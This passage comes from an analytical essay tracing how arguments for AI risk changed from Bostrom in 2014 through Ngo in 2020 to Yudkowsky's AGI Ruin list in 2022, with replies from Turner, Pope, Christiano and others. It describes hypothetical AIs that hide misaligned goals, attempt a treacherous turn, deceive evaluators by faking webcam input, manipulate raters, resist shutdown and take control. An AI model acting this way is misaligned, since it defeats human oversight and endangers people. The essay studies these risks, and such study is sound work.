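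In a second post, *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), Barnett tried to show that a system could be dangerous without searching. He imagined an agent that learns to land a spacecraft on the moon, where every landing pad in training is red. It learns a few rules, such as firing the thrusters to move left when the red ground is to the left. After release, the pads are blue and a crater is red, and the agent lands skilfully in the crater. Learning more about the moon wouldn't correct this behavior, because the agent already locates the red ground correctly.

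Barnett also argued in the post that such an agent could become very capable. Its rules could call powerful procedures, including searches, while the fault lay in the rules that decide when to call them. Hubinger replied that this was still optimization, with an objective that depended on the situation. He granted that simple agents could fail as the lander does. He said he was quite uncertain, but he doubted that anything without optimization would be capable enough to pose a serious risk. By then they largely agreed about what such an agent would do and disagreed about how to describe it. The example gives Hubinger some support, because Barnett's agent becomes dangerous only when he lets it use searches.

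In a footnote, *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes its concern as a system that pushes toward a coherent but unsafe objective. The paper assumes that search is sufficient to give a system such an objective, but says it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger calls the broader property, which doesn't require search, "objective robustness". A system has it if the objective shown by its behaviour stays in line with the training objective in new situations. Inner alignment is one way to achieve this, but only for systems that search. A system with objective robustness and a good training objective is trying to do the right thing, but it must also be competent for its actions to be safe. When a reader asked whether people count as mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said that they probably do but aren't central examples.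 A collection of habits probably wouldn't count unless the habits guided some kind of planning.

These definitions have their own problems. One reader of the post pointed out that nobody has said what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning is. The same reader couldn't see how an AI researcher who unwittingly builds a powerful misaligned AI would fall short of Hubinger's requirement of competence. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* suggests judging what a system is trying to do by its mesa-objective rather than by the objective its behaviour suggests. This avoids the trouble with inferring goals from behaviour, but only for systems that have a mesa-objective.

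Demski thought "internal search" was too vague for a proof and proposed replacing it with concepts that researchers could define exactly. They might try to rule out any serious error in new situations, heavy computation after training, or a compact representation of a goal. Ruling out serious errors would cover every case of inner misalignment, along with many errors unrelated to goals. He was less sure that the other two would cover everything dangerous.

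The definition of inner misalignment affects what evidence could refute the idea. If inner misalignment requires search, showing that advanced networks don't search would refute it. If it requires only a goal that differs from the training objective, networks could be misaligned without searching. But the broader definition loses some of the paper's support, because the toy model and the arguments about compression are reasons to expect search, and search was the authors' reason to expect coherent objectives. Someone who drops the search requirement needs another reason to think that a trained system will have a goal at all, and that the goal will be stable enough to bring the system into conflict with people.

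## 2020: Ngo's restatement and the first dispute over whether the argument had changed

The first disputes over whether the case for AI risk had changed since *Superintelligence* were mostly about the speed of AI progress. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) identifies three features of Bostrom's argument: the danger comes from a failure of alignment, AI capabilities jump suddenly instead of growing gradually, and existential catastrophe is therefore likely. He then examines later arguments that drop one or more of these features.

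According to Adamczewski, Bostrom needs the sudden jump in capabilities to explain how a single AI could gain a decisive advantage, why people couldn't solve alignment by trial and error, and why a treacherous turn is likely. One reader of the survey added that if capabilities grew gradually, people would presumably see weaker systems try to hide their goals and fail.

Christiano and Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, don't rely on the jump but still see misalignment as the source of the danger. If people deploy advanced AI throughout the economy before solving alignment, human values could slowly lose influence over the future. Other writers worry about dangers that don't involve alignment. People might misuse AI, AI might make war between great powers more likely, or competition might erode what people value. Adamczewski says that these newer arguments are generally less detailed than the early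 ones, and that it isn't always clear which of them motivate people in the field.

Adamczewski's list does not include inner alignment. He published the survey in May 2019, the month before the paper on learned optimization appeared. Christiano had explained in March how training might select policies that seek influence, but Adamczewski discusses him as someone who expects gradual progress. So none of the shifts in the survey gives a new reason to think that an AI would end up with the wrong goal.

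The speed of progress still matters for inner misalignment, because gradual progress helps only if people notice failures and can correct them. One reader of the survey doubted that people could do this. Even an obvious fault might be hard to fix, and people might keep using a system that was "aligned enough" for the time being. Deceptive alignment would make correction harder still, since the faulty system would look like a good one. But the first systems to try deception would probably be bad at it, and people might catch them.

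### One problem with two levels, or two problems

Around the start of 2020, a sceptic about AI risk and a defender of Bostrom's book argued online about what the newer arguments implied for the older ones. The sceptic thought the shift counted against the book. If Bostrom's arguments had been sound, he suggested, researchers would have refined them instead of turning to new ones. The defender replied that if someone describes a problem Bostrom didn't discuss, such as inner alignment, this is hardly evidence that Bostrom was wrong about the problems he did discuss. (The defender also didn't remember the book relying on a sudden jump.)

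The sceptic called inner alignment a refinement of the traditional argument rather than an example of the shift. The traditional argument, as he put it, was that a powerful system would maximise a utility function that might not match ours. Inner alignment added that there would be two functions, the loss used in training and the objective inside the trained AI, and that possibly neither would match ours. Researchers had split the problem of value alignment into two levels. The defender thought inner alignment was a separate problem, because developers could fail at either level alone.

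A version of the maze example makes it possible to check both claims. Suppose the developers want an agent to find its way out.

| | Developers reward finding the way out | Developers reward reaching any door |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pursues what the reward was for | It leaves the maze. | It may walk into a cupboard. The failure is outer. |
| Agent pursues red objects instead | It may stop at a red object. The failure is inner. | It may stop at a red object, and a door that earned full reward could still be a cupboard. Both failures are present. |

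The defender is right that each failure can occur without the other, as the top right and bottom left cells of the table show. But the sceptic also has a point. Let $V$ be what the developers want, $R$ the training objective and $M$ the goal the trained agent pursues. If $V=R$ and $R=M$, then $V=M$, so whenever an agent's goal differs from what its developers want, at least one of the two failures has occurred. It therefore makes sense to call them two levels of one problem.

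The reverse doesn't hold, because two errors can cancel out. Suppose the developers reward the agent for reaching any door, but every door in training opens onto daylight and the agent learns to seek daylight. It will ignore the cupboards and leave the maze, even though the developers rewarded the wrong thing and the agent learned to seek something other than what they rewarded. Nobody should rely on such luck, but it shows that the number of failures doesn't determine whether the final goal is bad.

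The sceptic and the defender also interpreted the old argument's "utility function" differently. The sceptic took it to be the AI's own goal, $M$, which would mean that the old argument already covered every way $M$ could differ from $V$. The defender took it to correspond to the loss function, $R$, which would mean that the old argument covered only the gap between $V$ and $R$. We can't tell from Bostrom's book which interpretation is right, because his programmer writes a goal in code and the machine has that goal, so $R$ and $M$ are the same.

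Bostrom's problem of value loading is broad enough to include both levels, but his main reason for expecting people to fail at it concerns only what programmers write. Inner misalignment therefore refines his problem and gives a further reason to expect failure, which could still apply if his own reason did not.

How much this reason adds depends on how strong the old one is. Let $p$ be the chance that the training objective is wrong, and $q$ the chance that the agent acquires a different goal even when the objective is right. Ignoring lucky cancellations, the chance of a wrong goal is

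$$p+(1-p)\,q.$$

If $q$ is, for illustration, 0.5, someone who thinks the training objective is 90% likely to be wrong should raise their estimate of the chance of a wrong goal only from 90% to 95% once they accept the inner problem. Someone who thinks the objective is 10% likely to be wrong should go from 10% to 55%. So a person who found Bostrom convincing might well see inner alignment as a detail, while for a person who didn't, it could be most of the case.

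Another commenter suggested merging the two problems from the other direction, making outer alignment an example of inner alignment in which the programmers could count as the base optimizer and the AI as the thing they select. The structure is similar, but programmers can think about what an objective might lead to before they use it, while gradient descent adjusts weights according to a score, without predicting what the network would do in a maze it hasn't encountered. Evidence that people have become good at choosing objectives is therefore weak evidence that training will instil them.

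### Garfinkel's doubts about the old argument and the new one

In July 2020, the organisation 80,000 Hours released an interview with Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom was director. Garfinkel said that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. One commenter objected that people had noticed the argument's problems before, but Garfinkel's criticisms had some weight because he was Bostrom's colleague and worked on AI risk himself. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* introduces 80 minutes of video responding to the interview, which it says lasted 158 minutes.

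Garfinkel doubted that AI would make a sudden jump, and he thought gradual progress would give people a much better chance to correct mistakes. He also questioned the step from "many possible AI systems would be destructive" to "people will probably build one". Engineers work towards systems that do what they want rather than choosing designs at random, so the number of possible destructive designs is little evidence of what they will build.

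His most direct challenge to the goal-conflict premise was that making AI capable and giving it the right goals would probably go together. Even if Bostrom's independence thesis is true, developers won't necessarily improve the intelligence first and attend to the goal afterwards. For example, a household robot that kept dust down by throwing out the carpets would be useless long before it was dangerous, and nobody would buy it until its makers found a better way to tell it what they wanted.

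This reply works well against an argument in which developers write a crude goal and then make the machine vastly more intelligent, but less well against inner misalignment. The robot's makers would improve the reward until the robot behaved well in the houses where they trained it, but it could still have learned any of several goals. However, Garfinkel's point about engineering also applies to the new argument, because the number of wrong objectives that fit the training data, like the number of bad designs, is weak evidence of how often training finds one.

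Garfinkel discussed mesa-optimization only briefly and thought nobody had yet worked out the case for it in enough detail. He also suggested that a system might learn the wrong goal because it was too simple to represent the right one, in which case more training might bring it closer to what people wanted. That would help with pseudo-alignment where a network has room only for a rough copy of its objective. It wouldn't necessarily help with the red-seeking agent, whose training mazes give it no reason to prefer doors, however long it trains. Greater sophistication could make deceptive alignment worse.

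Garfinkel recorded the interview about a year before its release, close to the publication of the 2019 paper. His complaint that the argument was undeveloped was fair at the time, and the paper itself called the work speculative.

A summary of the interview nevertheless called mesa-optimization the best current case for AI risk. A reader questioned this, noting that Garfinkel had found the argument undeveloped and that Shah had doubts about it too. In his 2019 review of the paper, Shah had said it was unclear whether mesa-optimizers would arise in practice, although he thought it quite likely if people built AI with general intelligence. By that December, he considered it very unlikely that most powerful systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense. So a careful reader could consider inner misalignment the best available argument without thinking it showed that conflicting goals were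 probable.

In an AI Impacts interview, Christiano also gave a fairly modest estimate, that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10%. He expected any change in his view to come mainly from evidence from more powerful systems. For instance, if worries about inner optimizers were justified, people might see an AI attempt a treacherous turn without causing a catastrophe.

One commenter on the interview thought Garfinkel had been too harsh on the classic arguments. The commenter said that the independence thesis and convergent instrumental reasons were sound as abstract claims, and that the mistake was to apply them directly to real AI systems without further premises. The newer arguments kept both claims and added some of the missing premises. This fairly describes what Ngo tried to do two months later.

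### Four premises about a second species

Ngo published *AGI Safety from First Principles* in September 2020. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do well across the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do. He found the existing arguments unsatisfying because he thought the early work was less relevant to modern machine learning and the more recent work was brief and scattered. He had meant to summarise other people's views, but ended up working out the case for himself without taking earlier claims for granted.

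He calls the result the second species argument. People control the fate of gorillas because people are more intelligent, and an AI more intelligent than people might come to control theirs. He breaks this into four premises:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Those goals will be misaligned with ours, meaning that the AIs will aim at outcomes we don't want and that trade off against our own goals.
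4. The development of such AIs would lead to them gaining control of humanity's future.

The second premise has no separate counterpart among the four premises in the reconstruction of Bostrom's argument. Bostrom mostly assumes that a superintelligence will have a final goal and pursue it consistently. A common defence of that assumption uses theorems showing that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Ngo doesn't find this convincing, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a rock lying still could be described as maximising its own stillness.

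Ngo prefers to treat agency as a matter of degree and lists six traits that contribute to it. A highly agentic AI understands that it is part of the world, considers a wide range of plans, and judges them by their outcomes. It also takes account of effects far away or in the distant future, acts as a unified whole, and adapts its plans when circumstances change. An AI could be very intelligent and have some of these traits only weakly. For example, one trained to answer questions might be good at describing plans but have no inclination to carry them out.

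Ngo points out that the convergent reasons for seeking power apply mainly to agents with large-scale goals. An AI whose only goal is to finish a task in the next five minutes has little use for vast resources. Training usually takes place on a fairly small scale, so he needs to explain where large-scale goals would come from.

Ngo answers that agents may form goals around concepts, then generalise those concepts to situations much larger than any they met in training. People evolved in small groups, where wanting status and security was useful, and some people now want to lead nations or shape the distant future. An AI that learned to value resources in small simulated worlds might similarly come to want them on a large scale. The comparison is suggestive, but it gives no estimate of how often goals would grow in this way rather than stay small.

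### Why the AI might understand and not care

Ngo's defence of the third premise almost reverses Bostrom's emphasis in chapter 8. Ngo's main worry is that an AGI would understand what people want and not care, because its motives came from training and weren't the ones its developers intended. He says that perverse instantiation is not his central example of misaligned AI. An AGI would probably understand very well what people meant by their instructions, since it would be trained on human data and on tasks that involve people.

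Bostrom had also granted that a superintelligence might understand its programmers and ignore their wishes. But the AI in his example ignores them because its code contains a different goal. Ngo's AI has no goal written into its code, and if it doesn't care about its developers' wishes, that is because training gave it other motives.

Ngo needs only a weak form of Bostrom's independence thesis, namely that highly intelligent agents could have large-scale goals that conflict with those of most people. He gives the example of psychopaths who understand morality well enough to predict and manipulate others but aren't moved by it. He doesn't need the stronger claim that nearly every goal is compatible with nearly every level of intelligence.

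To explain how training could produce the wrong motives, Ngo uses the split between outer and inner misalignment, which he presents as the standard picture. His outer problem differs from the one in *Superintelligence*. He agrees that nobody can write a formula for obedience, consent or helpfulness, but he thinks developers can get around this to some extent by having people judge what the AI does. The problem is then how to judge it well. People can't practically assess everything a system does in training. They may have to assess an action before its consequences appear, like scoring a move in Go without seeing the rest of the game. They may also reward an AI for misleading them.

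So by 2020 the old support had changed. The problem in 2014 was that the programmer failed to say what happiness was, whereas in 2020 it was that the evaluator, who recognised good behaviour well enough in ordinary cases, couldn't check all the behaviour that mattered. A machine that understood people perfectly would do much to solve the programmer's problem, but it might make the evaluator's worse, because it would also know how to impress an evaluator.

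In Ngo's account, the inner problem is that an agent may develop goals that differ from the training objective even when the objective is safe. He thinks this is likely when some subgoals are consistently useful for scoring well. Information, resources and power help with many tasks. If agents reliably earn more reward by obtaining them, training may select agents that want them for their own sake.

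This goes beyond the red-door maze, where the agent's liking for red things was an accident of the training data and not especially threatening. Resources and power are useful in almost any environment, so training might repeatedly instil a desire for them, which would bring an AI into competition with people. Bostrom's AI wants resources as a means to some other final goal. Ngo adds that training could make resources a final goal, so a bad outcome is more likely than if the wrong goals were arbitrary.

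Ngo gives an example in which developers reward an agent for following human instructions, hoping it will come to value obedience. The agent may instead obey because it wants to survive and knows that the developers shut down disobedient agents. Each time this desire leads it to follow an instruction, the reward strengthens the desire. An agent that values obedience and one that values survival would behave much alike until they could disobey without being shut down.

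The example assumes an agent that already understands shutdown and wants, at least slightly, to avoid it. Like the three-by-three grid in the 2019 paper, it is clearer about how training could preserve such a motive than about how the motive would first arise. The argument about useful subgoals is meant to fill this gap, since an agent usually has to keep operating to earn reward.

Ngo also explains why the two problems tend to occur together, though either can occur alone. If what people want is complicated, it is hard to put into a training objective, and a system is less likely to adopt it as a goal even when the objective is correct. He calls this a double penalty. In the earlier formula, complexity would raise both $p$ and $q$.

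Ngo sees several difficulties with the obvious remedy, which is to add training examples in which the good and bad motives lead to different behaviour, such as mazes with blue doors. Developers won't know which bad motives their agents are forming, so they won't know which examples to add. The most likely bad motives are also the most generally useful ones, such as seeking information, and it is hard to design an environment in which having more information leads to less reward. Large-scale goals would be clearest in large-scale situations, which developers can hardly create. Ngo expects an AI to understand its intended goals eventually, but by then its existing motives may be hard to remove and it may be clever enough to hide them.

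### Doubts about the split

Ngo uses the split but then warns that it is incomplete and can mislead. If a "safe" training objective is one that people would want an agent to maximise, he argues, none may exist in practice. An agent acting in the real world can usually get the most reward by taking control of the channel that delivers it. If the reward comes from human judgement, the best strategy is to manipulate or coerce the judges.

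A trained agent also receives rewards in only a tiny fraction of the situations it could meet. In the rest, its behaviour depends on how it generalises from what it has seen, and the reward it would have been given has no influence. Finally, researchers often change reward functions for practical reasons. For instance, they may add a bonus for exploring to stop an agent from settling too early on a mediocre strategy, without intending the bonus to describe what the agent should ultimately want.

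These objections make the two-by-two table harder to apply, because sorting an agent into a row requires knowing what the reward would have been in new situations. A line of code that rewards doors determines the reward in any maze, but human judgement may not, as in Shah's story of the captive programmers. The table is therefore much less clear for a system trained on people's ratings.

Ngo proposes treating the training objective as one tool among several, along with the design of the network and the environment. It is the most powerful of these tools, but it shapes an agent's motives through the rewards the agent actually receives rather than defining them. On this view, developers should worry less about what would happen if an agent pushed the objective to its extreme, and more about which kinds of thinking their whole training method encourages. They might produce very intelligent systems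 that aren't strongly agentic, and so avoid the danger without solving either half of the split. In 2022 he co-wrote a paper that drops the split.

The worry about extremes was central to Bostrom's 2014 argument. In his examples, an agent that maximises a flawed definition of happiness without limit resorts to electrodes or to endlessly replaying a recorded minute of ecstasy. If Ngo is right, such examples are a poor guide to trained systems, because no training run reaches those extremes and nothing guarantees that the trained agent wants them. This weakens Bostrom's main support for conflicting goals. It also means that finding an objective whose extremes are harmless wouldn't show that an agent trained on it is safe.

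### What stayed and what Ngo replaced

Ngo's final step also differs from Bostrom's, because he doesn't think superior intelligence automatically brings control. He argues that a modern person sent back to the Stone Age with nothing but modern knowledge probably couldn't take over the world. He considers both a single AI that improves itself rapidly and Christiano's scenario in which many systems gradually gain influence. Which of these happens, and whether people keep control, depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can inspect its reasoning, how tightly they restrict its use, and how well they cooperate.

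| Step | Bostrom in 2014 | Ngo in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage. | AIs may gain control singly or together, depending on speed, transparency, restrictions and cooperation. |
| Intelligence and goals | Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. | A weaker claim is enough: highly intelligent agents could have large-scale goals that most people would oppose. |
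| Reasons to seek power | Agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful. | This holds mainly for agents with large-scale goals, and training may also make power a final goal. |
| Having a goal at all | Mostly assumed. | A separate premise, supported by what training rewards and how goals generalise. |
| Goal conflict | Likely, mainly because people can't state what they want. | Likely, because people can't evaluate behaviour well enough and because training may instil other goals. |

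Ngo keeps the goal-conflict premise but changes most of the support for it. Unlike the 2014 book, he states outright that a system may acquire the wrong goal from the right objective.

Ngo's conclusion would have less support without the passage on inner misalignment, but it would still hold, because the outer problem also supports the third premise. Developers who can't evaluate behaviour well may reward an AI for misleading them, and the AI may come to want their approval by any means. That could lead to serious conflict once the AI is powerful enough to control the people who judge it.

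Ngo's argument loses more if we assume that every trained system adopts its training objective as its goal, as the learner in Bostrom's account of reinforcement learning does. A developer who evaluated behaviour perfectly would then have nothing to fear from the AI's goals, just as a developer in the 2014 argument would have nothing to fear after writing down exactly the right goal. Ngo would also lose much of his support for the second premise, because he explains how small-scale training leads to large-scale goals by saying that agents extend their goals beyond what training rewarded. For example, an AI that cared only about its reward in each short episode might have little reason to take over.

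Inner misalignment in the narrow sense is therefore one of several supports for Ngo's argument. The argument depends more on the broader idea that training shapes goals without fully determining them, which helps support two of his four premises. In his conclusion, Ngo ranks the premises by how confident he is in each, assuming the ones before it are true. He is most confident that people will build superintelligent AI, then that misaligned agents would gain control, then that the AIs' goals will be misaligned, and least confident that the AIs will pursue large-scale goals. He adds that his arguments about goals may rely too much on comparisons with people.

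## 2022: Yudkowsky's list makes inner misalignment an explicit reason for doom

Hubinger and colleagues called their case speculative, and Ngo was least certain of his two premises about AIs' goals. Yudkowsky (2022) had few such doubts. In June 2022 he posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points about why he expected AGI to kill everyone, on the forum LessWrong. He called it a poorly organised set of rants, which he published because he had failed several times to write something better.

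Yudkowsky would count it as success if an AGI could carry out some enormously powerful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't think anyone is on course to build such an AGI, but he doesn't think it's impossible. He says people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

Before the list begins, Yudkowsky says he assumes readers already accept that intelligence and goals are independent and that AIs with many different goals would have reasons to seek power. Both are premises of Bostrom's argument, and he does not defend them. They explain why an AI with the wrong goal would be dangerous, and much of the list is about why people would fail to give it the right one.

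### An exact loss function is not enough

In item 16, Yudkowsky makes the claim that *Superintelligence* lacks. He writes that training an AI very hard on an exact loss function (an objective that training tries to minimize) doesn't make the AI represent that function internally and keep pursuing it in unfamiliar environments.

He gives two reasons. One is human evolution. The other is that a real optimisation process has limited resources, and he expects the first solutions it finds that score fairly well not to have the training objective as their goal. He mentions "deep theoretical reasons" for this but doesn't set them out. The closest thing to a derivation is the 2019 paper's argument that a network can learn to pursue a proxy before it understands how the proxy relates to what training rewards.

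Yudkowsky says item 16 is "sufficient on its own" to rule out whole categories of naive proposals, which is a narrower claim than saying that inner misalignment alone dooms everyone. These proposals assume that optimising hard on a simple concept produces an AI that wants exactly that concept. A developer who planned to check the AI's goal before releasing it would not be making that assumption.

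Yudkowsky answers that developer in item 17, where he says that nobody has a general method for putting a particular inner property into a system or verifying that it is there. A loss function can score only what the system does, and a system with the wrong goal may behave well on purpose. If researchers learned to read a network's goals from its weights, item 17 would no longer be true, but item 16 could still be, because training might still produce the wrong goal as often as before.

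Yudkowsky introduces this part of the list by mocking people who treat a loss function as a wish and machine learning as a genie that grants it. Bostrom had similarly assumed that a reinforcement learner's final goal is the reward.

### Rewards and sense data

Items 18 to 20 are about the older problem of stating the right objective, as it applies to trained systems. When people supply the reward signal, an AI can earn reward by manipulating them, as Ngo had warned. Yudkowsky concludes in item 18 that an AGI strongly optimising such a signal would kill everyone, even if it were "perfectly inner-aligned" on it.

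Item 19 generalises this to anything that developers calculate from an AI's sense data. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $g(w)$ what a webcam records in that state, and $R$ the score that developers calculate from the recording. For any two states,

$$g(w_1)=g(w_2)\;\Rightarrow\;R(g(w_1))=R(g(w_2)).$$

The people in front of the webcam may be well in $w_1$, while in $w_2$ the AI has killed them and is showing the webcam a film of them. If the recordings match, no choice of $R$ can give $w_2$ a lower score than $w_1$. More sensors would make the deception harder, but Yudkowsky holds that some lethal state will match any given set of readings.

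Bostrom's programmer failed because he couldn't define happiness in code. This developer could have an excellent definition and still be unable to score happiness, because the score depends only on the recording. Item 19 also concerns inner alignment, since Yudkowsky says there is no known way to use rewards or sense data to make a system care about particular things in the world rather than about the data. He grants that people care partly about the world, and that an AI's goal might refer to something in the world by accident.

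In item 20, Yudkowsky says that human raters make predictable mistakes. If raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, for example, a system that learned their ratings perfectly would learn to be confidently wrong in those cases. Ngo has the same worry about evaluation, but Yudkowsky draws the much stronger conclusion that a system which perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters.

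He ends this group with two general approaches. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection. He thinks human values are too complicated for this, and adds that such a goal is "not just non-hand-codable, it is unteachable on-the-first-try". The difficulty Bostrom found in writing values down therefore also applies to teaching them.

The other approach is to build an AI that doesn't fully share people's goals but lets them correct it or shut it down, a property called corrigibility. Yudkowsky thinks this conflicts with reasoning that almost any capable planner would use, since being shut down would interfere with almost any goal. He compares instilling corrigibility to training a system that has learned arithmetic to say that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold during training, but he expects it to fail on problems very different from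 the training ones.

### Which items the conclusion needs

| Item | Claim | Type of failure | What Yudkowsky says follows from it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Developers must train at a safe level and hope that alignment carries over to a dangerous one. | Either | Many naive proposals fail. |
| 16 | Training on an exact loss function doesn't produce an AI that pursues it. | Inner | Proposals that rely on this fail. |
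| 17 | Nobody knows how to instil or verify inner properties. | Inner | He draws no separate conclusion. |
| 18 | An AI can earn reward by deceiving or replacing people. | Outer | An AI that strongly optimises the reward kills everyone. |
| 19 | Nobody knows how to point an AI at particular things in the world. | Both | Known goals based on sense data or reward are fatal if a powerful AI optimises them. |
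| 20 | Raters make systematic errors. | Outer | An AI that perfectly maximises their ratings kills them. |
| 21–22 | Capabilities generalise further than alignment. | Mainly inner | He draws no separate conclusion. |
| 23–24 | People can neither teach an AI their full values nor easily make it accept correction. | Both | Both general approaches look unworkable. |

Items 16 and 18 form a dilemma. An AGI trained on a reward comes to pursue either that reward or something else. Yudkowsky argues in item 18 that an AGI pursuing the reward kills everyone, and in item 17 that if it pursues something else, nobody knows how to choose or check what that is. That other goal might be good for people, so he needs further reasons to expect it to be bad.

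Under the removal test, the conclusion still follows from item 18 if we remove items 16, 17, 21 and 22 and assume that every system adopts its training signal as its goal. If we instead keep those items, remove the ones about outer misalignment, and assume that the loss function captures exactly what people want, item 16 still implies that the AI will pursue something else. Yudkowsky has said that alignment would be easier in this case but not easy, because training on the right function doesn't by itself create the right goal.

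Yudkowsky's case for doom needs only one of the two kinds of failure, provided that one is as likely as he thinks. If the chance of a wrong objective is 95%, and the chance of a wrong goal despite a right objective is also 95% (illustrative figures, not his), the chance that at least one goes wrong is 99.75%. Rejecting either reason entirely would lower that only to 95%. But Yudkowsky's list gives a reason to expect failure even if the developer states the right goal, which Bostrom's main argument did not.

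Item 3 is harder to remove than either. In it, Yudkowsky says that people must get alignment right on the first try at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure at that level leaves nobody to try again. He says practically all of the real danger comes from this. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked, and inner misalignment would be one more engineering problem that they got wrong at first.

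The alignment researcher Alex Turner, who thinks the split between outer and inner alignment fits real-world agents poorly, objects to how item 18 treats reward. He thinks developers don't need a signal that would be safe to maximise, because reward shapes how an AI thinks and the AI needn't value it. This is a good reply to anyone who would reject a training signal merely because maximising it would be disastrous. But it relies on a claim very like item 16, because it works only if training on a reward can produce an AI with a goal other than the reward.

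### Evolution as the one known case

The essays of 2007 used evolution to explain human motives. Yudkowsky now uses it as evidence about AI, and the inference has five steps:

1. Natural selection optimised human ancestors for one exact and simple criterion, inclusive genetic fitness. This is roughly how well an organism spreads its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who share them.
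2. The resulting minds are generally intelligent but pursue other things.
3. This is the only known case in which an optimisation process has produced general intelligence.
4. Training a neural network resembles natural selection in the ways that matter.
5. So training on an exact criterion will probably produce a capable AI that pursues something else.

A single case can't carry much weight by itself. Suppose we start with no idea how often such a process gives a mind the wrong goal, and treat every frequency from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After one case in which it did, the chance that it will happen next time is two thirds. If differences between evolution and AI make us count evolution as only a fifth of a case, the chance is about 55%:

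$$\frac{1+w}{2+w},\qquad w=1:\ \tfrac{2}{3},\qquad w=0.2:\ \tfrac{1.2}{2.2}\approx 0.55.$$

Yudkowsky's near-certainty has to come from his theoretical reasons, then, or from evidence of other kinds.

The first step is a simplification, though it is accurate enough for the argument. Natural selection favours different traits at different times. Dark peppered moths became common in English cities when factories blackened their surroundings, and pale ones became common again when the air improved. Fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, whatever the trait is. If we look at specific wants instead of fitness, people still largely want what selection made their ancestors want, such as sex and the safety of their children. But a single criterion can reward different behaviour in different circumstances. Winning at chess calls for attack in some positions and defence in others,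 and we can still train a program to win.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) disputes that the second step describes a failure. It argues that the rise of human intelligence was an enormous success at spreading genes, and that if misaligned minds usually ended in disaster, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that stopped reproducing. This is a fair warning against treating contraception as a catastrophe for human genes. But the second step is about what people aim at, and billions of people can exist because their ancestors wanted sex and food, without anyone wanting to spread their genes. The success so far also doesn't show that people will keep reproducing as they gain more power over their own lives.

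Turner disputes the third step. He points out that every person is a case of a learning process producing a generally intelligent mind with values. The brain starts with fairly crude reward signals, such as pain and the taste of sugar, and learns from them and from its own mistaken predictions. This process resembles neural network training more closely than natural selection does, and it has happened billions of times.

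If Turner is right, the third step fails but item 16 doesn't. People don't aim only at their own reward signals, just as they don't aim at genetic fitness, and Turner has described human values as an inner alignment failure with respect to human reward. His comparison supports the claim that a mind need not want the signal that trained it, though it gives a more hopeful picture of what the mind may want instead.

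Turner applied this to item 19 in the discussion below Christiano's reply to the list, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). People reliably come to care about real things such as dogs and other people, and hardly ever about door hinges. A physicist who learns to describe the world with quantum mechanics doesn't stop loving his family. So some mechanism must lead from crude rewards to values about the world, and researchers could study it.

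Another commenter agreed that human learning maps rewards to values fairly predictably, but replied that developers need to choose what the AI cares about, and succeed. Nobody chooses a child's values in that sense, and if evolution counts as having chosen, it didn't get what it selected for. Turner asked whether what's missing is a way to steer the mapping toward a particular target, and the commenter said it was. After this exchange, Item 19 still holds as a statement about what developers can't yet control, but it gives little reason to expect an AI to care only about its sense data.

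The fourth step is the weakest. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that natural selection doesn't train brains the way gradient descent trains networks. Selection changes the genes that set up a brain and its reward signals. The brain then learns over a lifetime from those signals, none of which is genetic fitness. Gradient descent instead uses the training objective to adjust the network itself.

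He also disputes the usual description of modern people as a trained system in a new environment. A person who uses contraception grew up in the city, with a new brain that learned from new experiences. They didn't learn their values on the savannah and then move there. In machine-learning terms, ancient and modern people come from different training runs with different data, so their different behaviour is unsurprising. The red-seeking agent in the maze differs because the same trained agent meets red doors first and blue doors later.

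Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy and proposes animal breeding as a better one, since developers can deliberately shape what they train. He thinks people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, it might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. One commenter who agreed with almost everything else in the post was pretty uncertain about this thought experiment, because a breeder, like a loss function, can select only on behaviour and might end up with some people who are good at seeming friendly.

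Pope concludes that if researchers understand why evolution turned out as it did, and those causes are absent from AI development, nobody should cite evolution in forecasts about AI. His essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and drew several replies. In one of them, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) calls the conclusion "quite a leap". He argues that by that standard people would have to discard nearly every comparison with past events, because the mechanisms always differ in some way.

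Mowshowitz is right that evolution is still some evidence despite the differences. It shows that a process which selects by a simple score can produce a brilliant mind that doesn't care about the score. But the differences Pope points out make it hard to infer from evolution that this will probably happen with neural networks. The fifth step therefore holds as a claim about what could happen, and the stronger claim needs an argument based on how neural networks learn.

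Christiano accepts a version of the claim without relying on evolution. He agrees that training an AI to maximise a reward doesn't generally motivate it to maximise that reward. He repeats his point from 2019 that a capable AI with almost any motive might score well in training just to keep its influence. He also agrees that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to maximise, which is most of what item 18 claims.

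In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the comparison with evolution, a character argues that experience contradicts the pessimistic view, since people train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time. They do, but that experience mostly concerns behaviour in situations similar to training, where an agent can do its job even if it has learned the wrong goal. For example, an agent that heads for red things still succeeds in a maze where the doors are red.

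### Capabilities that outrun alignment

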